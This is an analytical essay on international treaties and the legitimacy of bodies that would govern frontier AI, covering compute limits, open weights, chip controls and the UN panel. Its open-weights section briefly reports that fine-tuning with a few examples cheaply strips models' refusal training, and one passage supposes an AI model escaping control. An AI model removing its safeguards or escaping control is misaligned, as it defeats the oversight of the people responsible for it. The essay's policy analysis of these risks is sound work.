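Nuclear inspectors can measure the difference between reactor fuel and bomb material. Most power reactors use uranium containing 3 to 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. No equivalent test exists for AI models, because a model that helps a hospital secure its network may also help someone break into it. People drafting limits on AI therefore tend to cap the number of computing operations used in training, which inspectors can measure but which is only a rough guide to danger.

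A country could also lose much more by giving up frontier AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan became rich without the bomb. A country without advanced AI might miss out on income, medical progress and the ability to defend its computers, so peaceful access would have to be a larger part of the bargain.

A general halt on training larger AI models would bind the leaders too, so in that respect it could be fairer than the NPT, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons and build more. How much the halt helped everyone else would depend on where the treaty set the ceiling. If anyone could train models up to the level of today's best, followers could catch up while the leaders waited. Under a lower ceiling, the leaders could go on selling models they had already trained, while nobody else could legally build an equal. A treaty with that lower ceiling would be gatekeeping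 in effect, even if its only purpose were safety.

### When joining pays

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on limits and invite a country with a few data centres to join. All the numbers here are invented. Joining would cost the country $30 million a year in lost business and research, and an AI disaster would cost it $10 billion. The superpowers' agreement cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 5% to 2%, and the country's membership would cut it to 1.9%. Joining would therefore save the country 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million, in an average year.

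The superpowers could offer members access to advanced chips and models, which would be worth 25 to this country. They could give it a vote, worth 10 because the country could use it to help block harmful rules. Or they could refuse to sell chips to non-members, which would leave the country 25 worse off if it didn't join.

| Terms | If the country joins | If it stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
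| Limits only | 10 − 30 = −20 | 0 | Stay out |
| Limits and a vote | 10 − 30 + 10 = −10 | 0 | Stay out |
| Limits and access | 10 − 30 + 25 = 5 | 0 | Join |
| Limits, access and a vote | 10 − 30 + 25 + 10 = 15 | 0 | Join |
| Limits, and a penalty for non-members | 10 − 30 = −20 | −25 | Join |

If the treaty only imposes limits, the country stays out because the superpowers' agreement protects it whether or not it joins. It still benefits greatly, since that protection is worth 300 to it (3% of 10,000).

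A penalty can get the country in the last row to join using fewer resources than a reward would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, in general, enforcement gives countries more to lose by breaking an agreement, whereas verification only provides information. But because this country joins to avoid something worse, its government would have a good reason to cheat if it thought inspectors wouldn't notice.

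The promise of access also has to be believable. If the superpowers might withdraw access, and the country is offered nothing else, it should join only if it thinks the chance of getting access is above 80%, since 0.8 × 25 equals the net cost of 20. If the country also gets a vote, the threshold falls to 40%. The vote alone wouldn't justify joining, but it lets the country join with less confidence that the superpowers will keep their promise.

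A government that doubts the danger needs a better offer to join. If it thinks all the risks are a tenth as large, the reduction in risk from its own membership is worth only 1 to it. Access alone would then not persuade it to join (1 − 30 + 25 = −4). Nor would the penalty alone, because the government would rather lose 25 by staying out than 29 by joining. Nigeria's vice president, who at the UN rejected "paranoia" about AI, might reason this way.

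*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They could make that deal only before either had won, because a winner would have no incentive to share. Kenya has almost no chance of winning, so it can't offer such a trade. It can offer inspections and a refusal to shelter developers, but these are worth less to a country that has already won, so Kenya would be wise to ask for benefits that arrive early and are hard to take back, such as installed chips and downloaded models.

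### What the proposals offer

Finland and Norway made the most prominent government proposal in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for safety protocols that include independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. It asks governments to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

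The leaders add that this should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, so they had evidently heard the gatekeeping objection. They don't say who would vote in the new institution or who would pay for the expertise. The text isn't binding, so a country risks little by signing it.

| Region | Countries that had signed at the launch |
|---|---|
| Europe | 11: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain (and the president of the European Commission) |
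| Middle East and Türkiye | 3: Bahrain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 2: Kenya, South Africa |
| Central and South-East Asia | 2: Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| North America | 1: Canada |
| Oceania | 1: Australia |
| Latin America, the Caribbean and South Asia | None |

More than half of the first 20 countries to sign were European. Still, the signatories include a few countries that a treaty would especially need, such as the Netherlands for its lithography machines and the Emirates for their data centres. Kazakhstan, which had already joined both the American and the Chinese AI groups, also signed.

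By 25 September the list had grown to 26 countries, including France but not the United States, China, Britain, Italy or Poland, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that India and Japan had also not signed as of 22 September.

In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's "Paris Call" and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was too weak.

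At the other extreme, MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because those methods would make any fixed limit on computing less effective. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until researchers have a long record of solving the problem of control, which could take decades.

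The ban would affect far more than the largest companies. A training run of 10^24 operations costs only about $800,000 at $2.32 per hour on a modern chip, the rate estimated earlier for a busy national cluster. Many universities and start-ups could afford that. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1, now an old model, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows.

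The draft would also ban keeping more than 16 H100 chips' worth of computing power outside a monitored site. A hospital would need about 20 H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory, just to hold Kimi K3, so it could run the model on its own machines only if it let inspectors in. But adapting a small model on eight H100s for a week would take about 2 × 10^21 operations. This work would fall below both limits, so many of the projects that poor countries need most could continue without anyone's permission.

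In return, Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Non-members couldn't get advanced chips and might face economic sanctions. If these measures failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project in other ways. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governed the agreement. They could add other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

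In the terms of the invented example, the draft offers most countries access and a penalty but no vote. The leading AI countries would give up more than the five nuclear powers did, because they would stop advancing. But the ceiling is far below today's best models, and the draft is meant to preserve the use of existing AI, so American and Chinese companies could keep models that nobody else could legally match.

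The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, puts much more weight on what outside states would get. It treats wide access to safe AI and a fair distribution of the income from AI as reasons for international cooperation, alongside preventing misuse and loss of control. A framework convention sets general goals and usually leaves the hard commitments to later agreements. Governments used this approach for climate change in 1992, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. An outside state that accepted early limits in exchange for a share of income to be agreed later would take a considerable risk.

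### Open weights and misuse

Any treaty would also have to deal with open-weight models. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, which protects outside states from having their access cut off from abroad but also prevents developers from withdrawing a model when a criminal finds a way to misuse it.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo this training cheaply. In an experiment Gomes describes, researchers did so with ten examples for less than 20 cents. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could be enough. Limits on training compute won't stop this because it takes very little compute.

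Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, nevertheless argues that restricting open-weight models could reduce safety. Most countries can't train large models, so open-weight models are one of the few ways they can get AI they control. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and suppliers with weaker rules, where misuse is harder to see. Gomes also points out that the experiment worked on a closed model that customers could adapt through an API, so restricting downloads would solve only part of the problem.

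The evidence for this displacement is thin. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but at around $30,000 each that is only about 5,000 chips, or 1% of the number at Colossus 2. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. This shows that office workers ignore bans on chatbots, but it is weak evidence of whether restricting open-weight models would make it easier or harder for people who want to build weapons to do so.

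Another good argument for restriction is that when a company discovers a customer removing safeguards from a closed model through its API, it can close the account and fix the weakness for everyone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, and that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as special access for outside researchers. Such access could work well for a researcher checking a model for bias, but it is much less useful to a hospital that wants a model no foreign government can switch off.

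Gomes would put the controls in the chips. New chips would keep a tamper-resistant record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and lose some functions if they missed a regular check. Gomes accepts that older chips would stay outside the system for years. An IAEA-like body would oversee the system, and regional organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur would check compliance so that rich countries didn't do all the inspecting.

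The regional checks are essential because whoever renews the licences could slow down a country's chips. A model tied to approved machines would also lose much of what makes open weights attractive. If Washington held the keys, an outside state might be no more independent than if it used the model through an API.

A delay might be an acceptable compromise for some risks. Developers could hold back the weights until defenders had used the model to find and fix the most serious software flaws, so outside states would lose access for months rather than permanently. But those states would need to be among the defenders, and none of the countries named when Anthropic widened access to Mythos was in Africa or Latin America. A delay would also do little about biological weapons, since people's vulnerability to them can't be fixed the way software flaws can.

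### Shared danger and old pretexts

Unequal rules can be justified if the danger is real and shared. When each additional developer makes a disaster more likely, people in countries with no developers also have a reason to want fewer of them. In the invented example, a lack of perfect equality would be a poor reason to give up the treaty. Even a country that joins only to avoid the penalty is 280 better off than it would be with no treaty, because the superpowers' agreement is worth 300 to it.

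However, this depends heavily on the size of the danger. If the risks are a tenth as large, the country gains 30 from the treaty and loses 29 from being forced to join, so it comes out barely ahead. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, while the American president considers such worries a conspiracy. The leading companies hold much of the information that could narrow the disagreement. Dar accepted that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, but concluded that decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

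Powerful states have exaggerated dangers before. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. A closer parallel to AI is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. During the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and let companies export only weak versions for most purposes. Officials had a real security reason, because they wanted to read foreign enemies' messages, but the rule also gave ordinary customers abroad a worse product. Washington relaxed the rule in 2000, but much web software still supported the weak versions years later. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites, including some US government sites, to use them.

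The encryption rule had a genuine purpose and was unfair to foreigners, and the same could easily be true of limits on frontier AI. Outside states can judge the leaders' motives partly by what they are prepared to give up. Under MIRI's draft, American companies would stop training the larger models their investors are counting on, which would be a large financial loss to accept just to hold back countries such as Pakistan. But those companies would keep their existing models while others could not build equivalents. In return, outside states could reasonably ask for secure access to those models, or for a ceiling high enough to let them catch up.

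## What would make a global AI regime legitimate

A treaty on frontier AI would give somebody the power to set limits, inspect data centres and punish countries that refuse to join. Penalties and promises of chips might get outside states to join, but those states are more likely to follow a rule they dislike if they think whoever made it had the right to do so.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. An AI body could win governments' support with free cloud credits and still treat their citizens unjustly. Signatures and votes are evidence only that people believe the body has the right to rule, and not very good evidence, since a government may sign to get the credits.

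An institution can also have the right to rule without being fully just. If states supported only perfectly just institutions, they would have none. Buchanan and Keohane argue that this would hold back justice, because justice needs working institutions.

### Participation, procedure and results

Three common tests of legitimacy come from research on the European Union. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) describes them as input (whether people take part and get a response), throughput (how well the institution turns their views into decisions) and output (whether the results serve them). For a limit on AI training, the tests would be whether Kenya helped to set the limit, whether the people in charge published their reasons, and whether the limit made a disaster less likely.

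Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest test of participation, state consent. Many governments abuse their own citizens, so their consent has little moral weight. Poor countries also have little choice about joining a body like the World Trade Organization (WTO), because staying out would hurt them so much. The consent of democracies counts for more, but democracies tend to be rich and answer only to their own voters. A world democracy would need a worldwide free press and shared public debate, which don't exist.

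Buchanan and Keohane's own standard for a legitimate global institution has several conditions. Democracies that respect rights should continue to consent to it. It should not persistently violate basic human rights, it should provide benefits that no feasible alternative could provide much better, and it should keep its promises. Outsiders should also be able to get the information they need to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

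Buchanan and Keohane themselves raise the main objection, which is that an institution can avoid human rights abuses while rich countries still dominate it and take most of the gains. An AI treaty could prevent disasters, violate nobody's basic rights and still make the American and Chinese lead permanent. Buchanan and Keohane expect open criticism to produce fairer terms over time. That may be too slow for AI, because countries outside the AI race could lose most of their bargaining power before anyone revised the terms.

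### A say for everyone affected

Under a more demanding principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This has obvious appeal for people in Fiji, who would share the risks of a training run in California but have no influence over it.

But it is hard to say who is affected. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this depends on what the decision-makers choose, which depends on who they are. To be sure of leaving no one out, one would have to include everyone a possible decision might affect, which for frontier AI means everybody.

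People also have unequal stakes. The philosopher Thomas Christiano believes that votes ought to match stakes. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, points out that if this is right, a law is illegitimate when everyone had an equal vote on it but it affects some people much more than others. Giving each country one vote makes this worse, since Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, gets the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The freedom to stay out of an agreement normally reduces the problem, but a country that stays out of an AI treaty still faces the risks of AI.

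It would be more practical to give everyone affected a right to information, a chance to object and a reasoned answer, while a smaller group voted, than to give everyone a veto. A country like Fiji would have much less power than with a veto, but more than it has now.

### Five possible rule-makers

The five main candidates to make rules for AI differ greatly in whom they represent and how much computing power they could reach.

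| Rule-maker | Governments with a say | Share of world population | Share of known AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | About 21% | About 90% |
| G7 | 7, plus the EU | About 10% | 75 to 85% |
| UN body | 193 | Nearly everyone | Nearly all |
| China-led organisation (WAICO) | 37 by July 2026 | More than a quarter | 15 to 25% |
| AI companies | None | None directly | More than 80%, as owners |

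Most of the computing figures come from the UN panel's breakdown by location. They are upper limits on what each group could regulate, because a government with machines on its territory may not agree to rules for them.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

The best argument for a two-state deal is that the two countries with nearly all the frontier developers could settle the most important questions quickly. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which had been spreading fallout around the world. More than 100 other countries later joined.

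So far the United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh of eight. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as "light on details". In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

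Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" the AI makes and that no "major military operation" would begin without a human. An AI that chose targets on its own during a battle already under way could break the first version of the agreement without breaking the second. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so nobody can check which version the presidents meant. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side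 has explained how the agreement would work.

The agreement could still do a lot of good if it made an accidental war less likely. But it does badly on participation because no other country took part. It does worse on procedure because other countries can't hold the two governments to a promise they haven't seen.

### What two states owe the rest

Under international law, a treaty can't impose duties on a country that hasn't accepted them. The United States and China could therefore agree to limit their own AI without other countries' consent, much as they could cut their own arsenals. They would owe other countries more if the deal left those countries in danger or placed burdens on them.

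A legitimate regime would at least need to warn other countries about accidents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify any country that may be affected by a nuclear accident. The US-China channel, as described so far, would let Washington warn Beijing about an American model that had escaped control, but it includes no duty to warn countries such as Kenya.

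A dispute between the US and China can also hurt countries that have no part in it. AsiaOne reports that, in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. A data centre in Malaysia could lose business as a result. The parties to a fair two-state deal would consult the countries it was likely to hurt, publish the text and set terms on which others could join.

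### A club of rich states

Members of a small club can agree on detailed rules because they already trust each other and have skilled regulators. The G7 did this successfully when it created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The task force has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

The same example shows why outsiders may dislike such a club. The task force put Pakistan, which is not a member, on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring from 2018 to 2022. Two IMF economists, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that being listed reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Pakistan had real weaknesses, and the pressure led it to fix many of them. But a similar list for AI would let rich countries cut off investment to countries that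 had no vote on the standards.

Existing clubs also put little emphasis on what poorer countries most want, which is to close the gap between countries. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen international AI agreements and institutions from 0 to 2 on how much they emphasise this goal. None of the eight led by Western or like-minded governments got a 2, and six, including the G7's Hiroshima Process, got a 0. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they published their scores so that others can dispute them.

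### The UN and its scientific panel

The UN has the best claim to legitimacy through participation, because almost every government has a vote. Advocacy groups also have some influence there. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that their group proposed an international AI panel to a UN advisory body in 2023, and that this informed the body's recommendations. This is the group's own account of its influence, but the UN did create such a panel.

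Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States, which had demanded the vote, called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The objection is weak because the panel only reviews evidence, but it would matter more if the UN tried to regulate developers. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to the Inquirer, so the vote did not divide rich countries from poor ones or democracies from their rivals.

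Guterres called the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI "geographically diverse", as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports, and Mexico's delegate praised their balance. The resolution that created the panel allows no more than two members of any nationality. The United States and China can therefore supply at most four of the 40 members, or 10%, although their institutions produced 88% of the notable models in 2025. The limit prevents these two countries from outnumbering the others. But nationality is a rough guide to which country's experience a member brings, since a Kenyan scientist may have spent a whole career in California.

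Critics have also questioned the panel's independence. Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia nominated, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Some members come from companies and governments, as Minkara notes, so other conflicts of interest are possible. China urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". Many poorer countries would agree, but an independent panel should base that conclusion on evidence rather than a government's request.

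McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel must make political choices when it decides what counts as an opportunity or how countries should attract investment, despite its "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". McNeil also says that the panel's claims to independence need more evidence, and that the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable. The criticism of the panel's assumptions is fair, but McNeil offers no evidence that a company or government changed the panel's findings.

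At the February meeting, Britain suggested that the panel publish how it writes reports, uses evidence and handles disagreements. Outsiders could then check whether a member's employer had influenced a chapter.

### A China-led organisation

The strongest argument for WAICO is that any state can join, whatever its political system, and that it puts development first. Guey and colleagues found no established global body that combined these two features. They contrast WAICO, which accepts vaguer principles to gain more members, with Western clubs, which accept fewer members to keep shared values. This is a real gain in participation for governments that other clubs would never invite.

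Guey and colleagues also scored each institution out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO, then still only a proposal, got one point, the joint lowest score. It has since gained a founding agreement and members, but its voting rules aren't known, so a member can't tell whether it will have a say in decisions.

China has led a more clearly organised institution before, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016 and publishes each member's voting power. China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 75%. Britain, Germany and France joined anyway. If WAICO published similar rules, outside states could at least see how much control China had kept.

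### Standards set by companies

Companies know their models best and can change a safeguard within hours. Anthropic restricted Mythos before any government told it to. Engineers have also made good global rules without treaties. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's basic standards, lets anyone join its discussions and publishes its standards for free.

Okolo and Raji argue that companies such as Google, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards that other countries have to follow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) proposes a scale that gives private decisions with government-like authority the lowest rating for legitimacy, "failing", if nobody has authorised them democratically and the companies don't answer to the people affected. A frontier developer's decision about which countries' security agencies may use its strongest model probably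 comes close to that description.

Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that democracy may not be the right starting point for judging every global governance body. What counts as legitimate depends partly on the communities that have to accept a body's authority. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, won over environmental groups by sharing power with them. It divides its votes equally between economic, environmental and social members, and within each group equally between richer and poorer countries. AI companies could give hospitals, data workers and poorer countries votes on safety standards in the same way. But the council can't stop anyone from selling uncertified timber, and an AI version couldn't bind a developer that refused to join.

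### Whether broad bodies can act in time

The scores from Guey and colleagues give only weak support to the common assumption that a body must choose between being broad and being effective. The four institutions and initiatives open to all states average 2.0 out of five for their organisation, compared with 2.9 for the other eleven. But two of the four are Chinese projects that had barely begun. The other two, from the UN and UNESCO, each score 3, about the same as the average for the other eleven. The scores also measure whether an institution has a budget and voting rules rather than what effect it has.

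Slowness is a clearer weakness. Governments promised a scientific panel, and its first report came about 21 months later. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, as a source cited by Scher and colleagues estimates, it fell to about a seventh of its starting level in that time. A limit on training compute set at the start would have become far too loose by the end.

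Bodies with broad membership can move faster after a shock. Countries adopted the convention on nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. Both superpowers supported it, but they had little to lose by agreeing to issue warnings, whereas a limit on frontier AI would require much larger sacrifices.

Whether AI rules can work without the United States and China depends on what the rules cover. More than 160 countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, though the United States, China and Russia have not. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which they could do alone because the mines were theirs. Countries outside the AI race could likewise agree on how their hospitals test AI before buying it. But a limit on AI training that left out the United States and China would miss about 90% of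 the known computing power.

### Letting a small body decide

A broad assembly could set the goals and leave urgent decisions to a few experts. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer works partly like this. Expert panels advise its members, who can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without a new treaty. If members can't reach consensus, they can adopt the tighter limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The limits then bind every member, including those that voted against them.

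An AI treaty would need to change even faster. With a threefold fall each year, a limit that members revised every three years would become 27 times looser in effect between revisions. A small technical council could tighten the limit every few months, within a range that the full membership had approved.

Such a council would have a lot of discretion, which Buchanan and Keohane regard as a problem even in national democracies. Each extra step between voters and decisions weakens the voters' control. The membership could limit this danger by requiring the council to publish its reasons and by making every emergency decision lapse after, say, six months unless a wider vote confirmed it. But some evidence about dangerous models can't be published without helping attackers. Independent inspectors from several regions could see it in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the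 inspectors.

### Governments that don't speak for their people

Giving every government a vote in an AI body would not give every person a say, because many people live under autocracies. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 72% of the world's people did in 2024. That figure counts India as an autocracy, a label the Indian government rejects. A body that admitted only governments V-Dem considers democratic would exclude most of the world's people. It would also exclude China, without which a limit on AI would hardly work.

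Campaigners can bring in views that governments leave out, and tell an AI body things that a government would prefer to hide. Lean reports that before the UN's first Dialogue, the two networks of Southern civil society groups called the emerging AI order illegitimate and asked for a moratorium on systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as spyware and remote biometric recognition. Some Southern governments buy these systems. But nobody elected the campaigners, so their support can't replace the consent of elected governments.

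Governments still make the final decisions. For *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) studied documents and attended UN and military AI meetings, and found that states kept control of agendas, negotiations and implementation even where companies and campaigners took part.

A government gains little from a seat on an AI council if it has nobody qualified to fill it. If the council proposed a new limit on training, American officials could ask their own testing institute about the likely effects, while Fiji's delegate might have to rely on a summary from the people proposing it. The WTO's members faced a similar problem with trade law. In 2001 a group of them set up the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva, which gives poorer countries legal advice and represents them in disputes free or at reduced rates. A similar centre for AI could employ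 engineers to test models on poorer members' behalf and explain how a proposed rule would affect them before they voted.
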